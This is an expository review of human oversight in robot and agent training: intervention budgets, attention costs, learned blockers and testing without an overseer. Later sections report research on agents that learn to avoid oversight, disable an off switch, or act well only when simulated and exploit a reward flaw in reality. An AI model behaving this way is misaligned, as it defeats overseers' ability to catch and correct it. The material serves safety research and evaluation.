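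*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compares ways for an agent in a driving simulator to decide when to ask for help, using the same amount of expert data for each. Its own method, AIM, had a higher success rate than the other methods of this kind. Because the amounts of data were equal, this advantage can't be explained by AIM having more examples, which was a possible explanation in the ThriftyDAgger experiments. After 2,000 training steps in a simplified scene, AIM asked for help only near traffic cones and a roadblock.

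*Geometric Entropy* (2026) studied variety in demonstrations and offers a model for testing variety in corrections. Three people recorded demonstrations for a physical robot at five levels of variety in the shape of the movements, with 100 demonstrations at each level. With too little variety, the robot couldn't recover when its starting position changed. With too much, it learned several strategies for the same situation and could choose the wrong one or blend two that were incompatible. The best level depended on the task and the learner, and more consistent demonstrations worked better in larger datasets. A test of variety in corrections should therefore change which states the overseer corrects without changing how they correct each one.

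A correction also affects the rest of the episode, so its timing can influence both the example it supplies and the agent's later experience. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way to hold that experience constant. One agent acts and learns as usual, while a second learns from the same batches of data in the same order but acts only when the researchers evaluate it. Lee and Morgan could record one training run with corrections, then train several new agents from the recording, each with a different subset of the corrections. These agents would all learn from the same states and outcomes, so any differences between them would come from the corrections they learned from or from chance.

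Two more measurements would help explain why success stops near 64%. One is how often the trained agent passes each of the six critical states, which would show whether it is moderately good at all of them or still fails at particular ones. The other is the overseer's success rate when it controls every step. If that rate is also about 64%, more corrections are unlikely to take an agent that copies the overseer much higher.

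## What does a count of corrections leave out about the overseer's work?

A person who may correct the gearbox robot twice per episode still has to find the right two moments, so they must watch from the first step until they have used both corrections. If the second occasion comes late or never, they watch all or nearly all 30 steps. The budget counts at most two corrections and leaves out the time spent watching.

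In the four-step problem with random gains, a person with one intervention and the best thresholds watches 2.35 of the four steps on average, including the one where they intervene. With two interventions, they watch 3.31. The second intervention doubles the number of corrections but adds only about 40% to the steps watched.

Waiting for a better moment is less worthwhile when the time spent watching counts against the gain. Suppose we subtract 0.1 from the gain for each additional step watched. With one intervention, the thresholds at the first three steps then fall from 0.695, 0.625 and 0.5 to 0.515, 0.48 and 0.4. The average gain before the subtraction drops by only 3%, from 0.742 to 0.719, while the average number of watched steps drops by 21%, to 1.86. An overseer whose time is valuable should therefore intervene earlier than under the original thresholds.

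### Watching, deciding, acting and switching

The overseer's work has four parts. They watch the robot, decide whether and how to correct it, carry out the correction, and switch between the robot and whatever else they are doing. If these don't overlap, the total time is roughly

$$C = t_w W + t_d D + t_a A + t_s S,$$

where $W$ is the number of steps watched, $D$ the number of judgements, $A$ the number of corrected steps and $S$ the number of interruptions to other work. Each $t$ is the time that one of these takes. A budget of corrections limits only $A$.

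The same two corrections can take different amounts of a person's time, depending on how they oversee the robot. Suppose each step of the gearbox task takes two seconds, so a full episode lasts a minute. A person who watches throughout spends one minute, including the time for decisions and corrections. If the robot instead stops and calls when it needs help, the person can do other work between calls. But they might need ten seconds after each call to return to the robot and see what is going on, and each correction takes another two. Two calls that both lead to corrections take 24 seconds. Six calls, of which four are unnecessary, take 64 seconds, which is longer than watching the whole episode.

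Interruptions also harm the overseer's other work, which is why Hoque and colleagues counted the pairs of cards their participants found between calls. Spending less time on decisions could make the corrections worse, and many corrections in the Q-OIL study were already no better than the robot's own action.

### Four and a half hours of Atari

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how much watching it takes to prevent every serious mistake during training. They defined one kind of mistake as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

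For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network, called the blocker, then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over. The game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

With the blocker, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The blocker had to stay on permanently, because even a Pong agent that had mastered the game attempted the forbidden move about once in a hundred episodes.

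Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}},$$

the time per judgement multiplied by the number of judgements. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds on average. The blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so the person had to make $166 \times 120 = 19{,}920$ judgements. At 0.8 seconds each, this takes 4.4 hours.

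An overseer has to watch longer to collect examples of rarer mistakes. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. The researchers estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames would take about two and a half years.

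At the same pace, 100 episodes with the gearbox robot would require 3,000 judgements, or 40 minutes. Suppose the robot cracks the housing in one episode out of 50, and the person wants 20 examples of the action that causes the crack. To make those 20 corrections, they would have to watch about 1,000 episodes, which would take almost seven hours.

A falling intervention rate can be misleading. By the end of training, the operator in Gong and colleagues' study rarely had to intervene. But an operator who has to notice the last few errors still watches as many steps per episode as at the beginning, while making fewer corrections.

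The Atari catastrophes were also easy to judge. The researchers chose mistakes that a person could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong was unsuitable, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. Each judgement would take longer in tasks with errors like that, and the person might have to watch much more of the game to find the right moment to intervene.

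An early version of the Road Runner blocker shows the risk of handing the overseer's job to a trained model. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right time and repeating part of the first level. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. By then, nobody was blocking its actions by hand. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training examples and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. This was a much better use of human time than the hours of watching, but it came too late to prevent the earlier deaths.

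Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but the rule that calls them back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. For some tasks, the system could also block any unfamiliar action and send it to a person to judge later, so nobody has to be constantly ready. This requires an agent that can wait for the decision, so it would often suit a robot holding a gear but not a car on a motorway.

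### Letting the agent ask for attention

A year earlier, in 2016, *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, by Amir, Kamar and colleagues, tested a way to avoid constant watching in Pac-Man. The triggers that Torrey and Taylor compared work only if the teacher sees every state until the advice runs out. Watching that much is tiring for a person, and it can require a lot of communication even when the teacher is a program.

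Amir and colleagues therefore split the decision into two parts:

1. **The student asks for attention.** One version asks when the importance of the state, calculated from the student's own Q-values, is above 50. Others ask when those values are close together, which suggests uncertainty, or when the state is unlike any the student has visited.
2. **The teacher decides whether to advise.** It looks at the state and applies its own, more reliable test, such as mistake correcting with an importance threshold of 200.

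After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs help, then stops watching until the next request. This avoids some switching of attention, since one mistake often leads straight to another.

The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. The student's estimates are poor early in training, so its requests don't reliably show where advice is useful. But the student's threshold is 50 and the teacher's is 200, so the student can ask too often without wasting advice, because the teacher can look and say nothing. The arrangement fails if the student never asks. A student that hasn't yet learned how dangerous ghosts are may rate its actions as nearly equal just before one catches it, and so not ask for advice.

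Amir and colleagues measured attention by counting the states that the teacher had to assess, and separately recorded how long the teaching period lasted. Which measure matters more depends on the situation. A person in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway, so how often they have to look at the road matters more. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot wants to finish and leave, so the length of the teaching period matters more.

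With constant monitoring, mistake correcting produced the fastest learning, with an average score of 3,056 after 200 training episodes, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. It also kept the teacher busy for about 90 episodes, because the teacher saved its advice for important mistakes. A teacher that corrected every mistake used up its advice in about 10 episodes.

When the student asked first, it needed less of the teacher's attention than with constant monitoring and learned about as well. But the teacher was a program, so the experiment counted the states it assessed and didn't measure how tiring the work would be for a person. A person who assesses six steps per episode instead of 30 has less to look at, but they may not be able to do much else if the requests come at unpredictable times over 100 episodes.

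### What a question costs the person who answers it

Even when a person only has to respond to requests, some requests take more effort than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to include this in their tests of customer-service agents. The attention cost of a session is the sum over all its questions $q$ of

$$1 + e(q) + w(q).$$

Each question counts for 1 unit plus its reading effort, $e(q)$, and its avoidability, $w(q)$. Reading effort is $1 - r/20$, where $r$ is a readability score from 0 to 20. Avoidability is $1 - v/10$, where $v$ is a score from 0 to 10 for how useful the answer is likely to be. A language model supplies both scores. Reading effort and avoidability each range from 0 to 1, so the total for a question is between 1 and 3 units.

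Suppose an agent asks a customer to confirm an order number when the customer has only one order. If the question scores 16 for readability and 2 for value, it counts as $1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2$ units. An equally readable question about which replacement the customer would accept might score 9 for value, because only the customer knows the answer, and so count as 1.3 units. In a simple count, the two questions are equal.

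The table shows what happened under each cap, compared with unlimited questions. The last column leaves out the reward that agents earn without asking anything:

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column understates how much reward the caps give up. An agent that never asks already earns about 35 of the 49 points that it would earn with unlimited questions, so a cap of one loses half of what the questions add. Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. The questions that a cap of three removes bring only about 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, roughly half the average, so someone who values a unit at more than about two points is better off with that cap.

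Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations, without knowing their scores, to test the cost formula against human judgement. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions but different attention costs. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The usefulness of the questions accounted for most of this agreement, and on its own it matched the annotators' judgements 73.6% of the time. The number of words in the questions matched them 56.7% of the time, little better than chance.

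In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. The annotators said its questions were the greater burden in 90.8% of answers, but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions therefore seems to be a weak guide to how tiring a conversation is.

Only two people annotated the conversations, and they read them rather than taking part. Zhang and colleagues also chose equal-count pairs with clearly different costs, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower. The formula also ignores timing. It treats a question the same whether the customer is waiting for it or has gone back to work, so it leaves out the effort of switching tasks.

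The cap applied while these agents were in use, and they didn't learn from the answers, so the results are about assisted performance. A question that looks avoidable under this formula could still be worth asking during training if the answer helped the agent in later sessions.

### An overseer that watches less as its trust grows

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) counts watching as part of the overseer's burden. It studies language models that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a model told to ship the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft, although there is only one. The researchers alter the model's internal computations to prevent such questions, then test whether an overseer has less to do.

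The overseer is a simulation that watches some episodes and skips others. Its burden is

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $W$ the number watched and $I$ the number of interventions in the watched ones. An intervention therefore costs twice as much as watching an episode.

The overseer watches each episode with probability $1-t$, where $t$ is a trust score that starts at 0.5. Each watched episode without a failure raises $t$ by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.95, but a failure in a watched episode sets it to zero. It then takes ten watched episodes without a failure to return $t$ to the maximum.

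With one of the models, Phi-4, most of the burden was watching. In one test of 200 episodes, the overseer watched 61 and intervened in 10, for a burden of $(61 + 20)/200 = 0.405$. The researchers then trained small changes into part of the model and tested it again. They repeated the whole procedure three times:

| Repetition | Burden before and after | Reduction in burden | All failures before and after | Reduction in failures |
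|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405, 0.290 | 28% | 28, 10 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.535, 0.270 | 49.5% | 38, 15 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.430, 0.120 | 72% | 33, 3 | 91% |

In the first repetition, the model made 64% fewer errors, but the overseer's burden fell by only 28% because the overseer still watched 48 episodes. The overseer's trust recovers slowly, so the overseer doesn't immediately watch less when errors fall. A person supervising a robot might behave similarly.

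The measure is also unstable. Zavattari and colleagues found that in samples of 30 episodes, changing a single verdict could alter the burden greatly. The trust rule can be used to calculate an example in which the overseer watches the first of 30 episodes and the other 29 contain no failures. If the overseer judges the first episode a success, it watches about 5 episodes in all, and the burden averages 0.18. If it judges the first episode a failure, trust drops to zero and the overseer watches about 11 episodes, which raises the burden to about 0.42, mainly because of the extra watching.

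Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a different test, on 200 episodes with the model Qwen, the researchers changed only the random numbers that decide which episodes the overseer watches. Over 1,000 such changes, the estimated reduction in burden ranged from 45% to 95%. They therefore also report the total number of failures, including those the overseer missed, which doesn't depend on which episodes the overseer watches. Human annotators agreed closely with the rule that identifies failures, but nobody has tested whether people's trust rises and falls as the simulation assumes.

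Another weakness is that failures in unwatched episodes add nothing to the measured burden. At maximum trust, the overseer watches one episode in 20. If the agent suddenly began to fail every time, the overseer would take an average of 20 episodes to notice, and none of the earlier failures would count. This may be acceptable when the failures are needless questions, but for a robot that can crack a housing, the measure would need to penalize missed failures. Otherwise, an overseer could achieve a low burden by not looking.

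### Robots that handle most of their own rescues

*UniIntervene* reduces human corrections on real robots by giving both the timing and the rescue to a learned model. The model estimates the robot's progress towards completing the task as a value $V$ between 0 and 1. At each step it predicts a risk score based on the last eight changes in this value:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}).$$

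Here $\Delta V$ is the change in value from one step to the next, and 0.005 is the minimum acceptable progress per step. If the robot has been stuck at a value of 0.3 for eight steps, the score is about 0.02. If it has just reached 0.3 and has been gaining 0.02 per step, the score is about −0.06. A predicted score of zero or more starts a rescue. The model then searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation, picks a more promising state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards a state like it.

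The researchers tested UniIntervene on five tasks with one robot arm: picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They compared it with HIL-SERL, in which a person decides when to intervene. The trained robots succeeded in 88 of 100 trials with UniIntervene and 81 of 100 with HIL-SERL, a difference that could easily be chance. The reduction in human control was much larger, from 34.3% of training steps with HIL-SERL to 14.6% with UniIntervene.

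Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns during training when to give control to the robot's own policy and when to one of two automatic helpers. One steers the gripper back to the path of a successful demonstration. The other is a program written around the structure of the task, which uses estimated object positions to plan movements such as reopening the gripper and trying a grasp again. The system pays a small penalty for each use of a helper. It was tested on three of the earlier tasks, plus moving a ring and inserting a USB plug:

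| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

People did almost none of the correcting with the newest system, but some form of intervention, nearly all of it automatic, still controlled the robot for 56% of training steps. On the ring task, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end.

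Some of the human work may also happen before training instead of during it. When the researchers removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so the low rate of human control depends on having a suitable program for each task. The intervention rate doesn't include the time spent preparing that program.

Comparisons of intervention rates also depend on the operator. HIL-SERL required human control for 30.5% of steps on the whiteboard task in the first paper and 63.1% in the second. Both papers report the same rates for UniIntervene, 10.9% on the whiteboard task and 15.8% on the tube task. The second paper may have reused the first paper's measurements, in which case its comparison with UniIntervene isn't entirely like for like.

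In both systems, a person remains responsible for stopping the robot if it does something unsafe. They can only do this if they see it happen, and neither paper measures how long anyone watched. For the USB task, the successor trained for 29 minutes, and a person controlled 0.96% of the steps, which is about 17 seconds. With HIL-SERL, the same 29 minutes would include about 15 minutes of human control. If the operator has to stay alert throughout, the successor saves a lot of tiring work at the controls, but the operator still spends the full 29 minutes supervising.

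The operator could leave only if something else reliably detected when the learned model was wrong. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that poor value estimates would start rescues too early or too late. A program derived the trigger's training labels from these same estimates, so checking the trigger against the labels can't reveal errors in the estimates. If the model wrongly scores a badly tilted shaft as progress, it won't start a rescue, and its records will show nothing unusual.

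*UniIntervene++* has a more independent check, because it regularly compares the robot's unassisted movements with a demonstration. But this comparison can miss errors, such as a gripper following the right path with nothing in it. A person could look for such errors by reviewing a random sample of recordings after each training session, including episodes in which the model did not intervene. This would take much less time than watching live, and the person could do it at any time. It would not prevent the first cracked housing, so it suits tasks in which a mistake requires little more than another attempt.

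## What does testing the agent without oversight show?

To measure how well an agent performs on its own, researchers stop training, set the intervention budget to zero and run the trained policy on new episodes. With no human to intervene, the success rate depends on what the agent has learned.

The policy has to stay fixed during the test, because an agent that kept learning could adapt to the overseer's absence. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes made before an agent settles on a policy from changes made afterwards, when the policy can no longer adapt. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but slips to the wrong side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right gets it 70% of the time. If the cheese starts appearing on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that can learn will switch sides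 and do as well as before, while a mouse with a fixed policy will keep going right and succeed only 30% of the time. Similarly, a policy fixed after training can't adapt when the overseer is withdrawn.

With a budget of zero, the agent should get no help from programs or people. The agents in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* could still call for help during the test, so their scores measure assisted performance. Saunders and colleagues' Atari agents needed their learned blocker permanently. When testing a physical robot, a person can stand by with an emergency stop, as long as each use ends the episode and counts as a failure.

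### How help hides differences between agents

Suppose again that a task has ten steps and the agent has a 10% chance of an error at each. An error ends the episode unless the overseer undoes it, and the overseer can undo at most $B$ errors. The agent then succeeds if it makes no more than $B$ errors, which has the probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{B} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k}.$$

The table also gives the results for a worse agent and a better one:

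| Chance of error at each step | Alone | One error undone | Two errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 67.8% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 91.4% | 98.8% |

The agent would fail about two times in three if it worked alone, but someone who saw only the 93.0% might think it was nearly ready to do so. Help also makes good agents harder to tell apart. Halving the chance of error from 10% to 5% raises the success rate by 25 percentage points when the agent works alone, but by only 6 when the overseer can undo two errors.

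The same thing happened in Hoque and colleagues' experiments. On the ring-threading task, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for the robot whose supervisor chose when to intervene. With help, both robots succeeded in all 20 trials on that task and all 15 on the cable task.

The two single-score versions of ThriftyDAgger produced robots that did equally well alone but differently with help. The robot that called for help in unfamiliar states succeeded in 18 of 20 assisted trials, and the robot that called when success looked unlikely succeeded in 12. In successful episodes, the first called 1.4 times on average and the second 0.3 times. With so few trials, the difference could be chance, but it suggests that assisted performance depends on whether the robot calls when it needs to, which a test without help can't measure.

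Recordings of assisted episodes contain some information about how the agent performs alone. In the ten-step task, the agent finishes without intervention in 34.9% of episodes, which is exactly its success rate alone. This estimate works only if the overseer never intervenes when the agent would have succeeded anyway. Precautionary interventions make the agent look worse than it is. If the policy changed during recording, the recordings mix the results of several policies.

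### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

Many studies report how often people intervene during training, but a falling rate does not necessarily mean that the agent is becoming more autonomous. In the experiments of *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from inconsistent human interventions, the rate fell for every method tested. GAINS ended with the lowest rate, which the paper presents as a sign that the robot could complete the tasks entirely by itself.

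The intervention rate can also fall because the overseer notices fewer errors. Suppose the gearbox robot makes one error per episode on average throughout training. At first the person notices 90% of the errors, but by the end of a long afternoon only 60%. Interventions fall from 0.9 to 0.6 per episode, although the robot is no better. The rate would have fallen by the same amount if the person had stayed alert and the robot had made a third fewer errors.

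The success rate during training may help distinguish these cases, because unnoticed errors cause failures. It helps less if the person has become more trusting. Someone who stops making unnecessary corrections will intervene less often while the robot succeeds as often as before.

Under a hard cap, the intervention rate can also stay level while the robot improves. If the robot makes six errors per episode at first and three later, a person allowed two interventions per episode may use both in nearly every episode throughout training.

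The rate also depends on how control is handed over. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which robots detect their own failures and call a person, cut its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, while an earlier system called Sirius cut its rate by 8.8. But ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round because of the way it rewinds the robot after a failure, so it had more room to reduce its rate. *AutoIntervene* (2026) points out that if an operator returns control manually, the length of the intervention depends on when they press the button. The operator may keep control through several steps that the robot could have managed, and these all count as steps under human control.

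### Why an agent may do worse alone than expected

If a person straightens the gearbox shaft whenever it begins to lean, the robot never learns what to do when the shaft leans further. In their review of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues warn that rescues can hide the original mistakes from the learner unless the system keeps both the steps before each rescue and the correction.

Suppose that in the ten-step task the agent could learn to recover from half of its errors, but only with practice. If an overseer undoes every error immediately, the agent never gets that practice and succeeds alone in 34.9% of episodes. With practice, its chance of an error it couldn't recover from would be 5% at each step, and it would succeed in 59.9%. A small budget helps here because it leaves some errors for the agent to deal with. Zhao and colleagues' rule of sometimes letting a failing robot continue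 until the episode times out has the same advantage.

An agent may also come to depend on help because of how the software records an override. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) studies safety filters, programs that check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones. Suppose the robot proposes pushing down on a leaning shaft, and a filter makes it straighten the shaft instead. If the software records the proposal with the good result, pushing down appears to work, and the robot may do it when there is no filter. If the software records the action the robot carried out, it links the good result to straightening.

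According to the paper, algorithms that learn only from their current policy's own actions need a record of the action the agent proposed, while those that can learn from other sources can use either action. The paper acknowledges that an agent may come to depend on the filter, but doesn't treat this as a problem for its own agents because they keep the filter during evaluation.

The test may also contain situations that never came up in training. If a person always places the gear at step 4, the robot practises the later steps with a neatly placed gear, but in the test it has to continue from its own less neat placement. If the agent can see how many interventions remain, that count may also be unfamiliar. With a budget of two in training, it can't reach zero before step 3, but in the test it is zero from the start. Running some training episodes with no budget would give the agent experience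 of this.

### Algorithms that ignore overrides and algorithms that adapt

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out how several learning algorithms respond to overrides if they have unlimited practice. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent always carries out the action that its policy selects. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds a rule

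$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, this is the policy's own probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can describe an overseer who first simulates how the agent would behave elsewhere. A fixed budget also fits the model if the state includes the number of interventions left.

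Three of the algorithms learn a Q-function. After each step, they compare the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted value of an action in the next state. They differ in which action they use:

- **Q-learning** uses the action with the highest value.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the agent carries out next, which may be an override.

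The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies under the overseer and moves towards those that earn the most reward, without estimating the value of individual actions.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa end up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the present action, so it can learn to head for states with less oversight. The evolution strategy can learn this too, and can also learn to behave in ways that give the overseer no reason to intervene. Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it learns from its own current policy, which contradicts earlier researchers' suggestion that algorithms that learn this way adapt to overrides.

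HIL-SERL's value update resembles Virtual Sarsa's because both assume that the robot's own policy will choose the next action. But the proofs require the agent to take every action in every state repeatedly. If the person always stops the robot from pushing down on a leaning shaft, the robot never learns what pushing does, however much it explores. So the guarantee doesn't cover actions that the overseer always blocks. The proofs also assume a table with a separate value for each state and action, whereas a robot with a camera needs a neural network.

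In the main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the setting it didn't choose. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. The reward has a flaw, and exploiting it earns one more point in either setting. Before the agent acts in reality, the overseer simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3 points.

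Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The rewards in the last two columns follow from the rules of the task:

| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward with overrides | Average reward once they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | 1.2 |
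| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8 with or without the overseer.

Once overrides stop, the Q-learning agent exploits the flaw in reality in 90% of episodes. Its reward rises by 5.4 points because it can now do what the overseer had prevented. A test without oversight should therefore check how the agent earned its reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may still be preferable, because its repeated attempts during training make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

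The evolution strategy's agent is harder to catch. It behaves well in simulation, so the overseer never intervenes, but it exploits the flaw whenever it is in reality. Its reward stays the same when oversight ends, and a test in simulation would find nothing wrong. To catch this behaviour, one would have to test the agent in reality or in a simulation that it can't distinguish from reality.

A smaller experiment shows dependence more directly. The agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, but its choices are modified so that it is most likely to carry out the actions its policy favours least. Q-learning always selects the best action and earns an average of −0.46. The evolution strategy selects the worst action 65% of the time, so it usually carries out the best one, and earns 0.55. If the modification stopped, Q-learning would earn 1 and the evolution strategy would earn about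 −0.63.

Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds. In one, an overseer may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press it. Without the overseer, agents that had learned to press the button would still make the unnecessary detour to it.

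In the other grid world, the agent earns a small reward for drinking whisky, but afterwards 90% of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it. Ignoring the random actions is a mistake here because the whisky still causes them in the test, whereas the overseer is gone. A designer can make Q-learning avoid the whisky by recording the action the agent intended instead of the one it carried out. The random actions then look like part of the environment, so Q-learning takes them into account. If the software records intended actions when a person overrides the robot, the robot also learns to take the person's help into account.

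### What a sound test reports

The number of test episodes limits what a test can say about rare failures. If an agent never fails in $n$ episodes, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which gives roughly $p = 3/n$.

| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
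| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Lee and Morgan used 256 test episodes. A robot that succeeded in all 256 could still fail about six times a day at a factory that makes 500 gearboxes a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 50 hours of testing at one minute per attempt, or longer if it failed even once. Robot studies often use far fewer than 256 episodes. *UniIntervene* tested each task with 20, and *UniIntervene++* with three evaluation runs of 20.

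These limits apply to one trained agent. Evaluating a training method requires repeating the training with several random seeds. Suppose five training runs produce robots that succeed in 50%, 55%, 65%, 70% and 80% of 256 test episodes each, an average of 64%. If the results are treated as 1,280 independent episodes, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Treating each run as one observation gives a margin of about 15 points, because another run could easily produce a much better or worse robot.

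The starting states should also be new to the agent, and nobody should have used them to choose which version of the agent to test. Suppose a laboratory saves ten versions during training, each with a true success rate of 60%, and tries each on 20 episodes. The best result will average about 76% through luck. The laboratory can avoid this bias by testing the chosen version on fresh episodes. A starting situation that occurs once in 500 episodes has a 60% chance of not appearing in 256, so testers should include such situations deliberately and report the results separately.

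Luo and colleagues add that trials with the same scene or reset procedure may not be independent, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the usual formulas give. They also recommend reporting who judged success and whether the judges knew which method was being tested. In their review, they couldn't establish who or what scored HIL-SERL's final trials, or whether the scoring was separate from training. For laboratories that can't run many trials, they suggest AnyRank, which gives more trials to policies that are hard to tell apart and needs up to 50% fewer trials than earlier rigorous ranking methods.

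A report should separate different kinds of failure, since running out of time wastes one attempt but cracking the housing ruins a gearbox. It should also describe the overseer used in training. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared learning methods using several simulated overseers, and the ranking changed with the rule for intervening. HIL-SERL did better when interventions came at random and worse when they depended on how poor the robot's action was, a rule that favoured HG-DAgger. Only an overseer that intervened when progress stalled reproduced the ranking found with people. The method that performs best with a simulated overseer may therefore not perform best with a human one.

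The test should cover several budgets, including zero and the budget used in training. Using the same starting states for every budget reduces the noise from differences between episodes. For the ten-step agent, the success rates would be 34.9% with no interventions, 73.6% with one and 93.0% with two, so a buyer can see how much each additional intervention helps.

### Should the test leave out the overseer?

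The main argument for testing without an overseer is that it isolates what the agent has learned. Two laboratories can compare their agents even if one has a more skilful operator, and nobody can raise the score by intervening more often. Testing this way is also relevant for a manufacturer whose customers will use the robot without an overseer.

Testing an agent without an overseer can be misleading if the system will always have one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same safety filter can still learn the best policy that satisfies the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns to do its task without triggering unnecessary overrides. Removing the filter would test these agents in conditions they were never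 meant for, and could be dangerous. Neither approach requires the agent to avoid unsafe actions by itself, and the 2025 paper notes that a policy unaware of its filter may attempt them repeatedly.

But a person is less consistent than a filter. A program can apply the same check in training and in use, while a person gets tired, looks away or reacts too late. Suppose the overseer of the ten-step task can undo two errors but is distracted for the whole of one episode in ten. The success rate is then

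$$0.9 \times 93.0\% + 0.1 \times 34.9\% = 87.2\%.$$

About half of the failures would happen in the 10% of episodes that nobody was watching. A system with a human overseer therefore needs tests both with and without oversight, and ideally a third test in which help sometimes arrives late or not at all.
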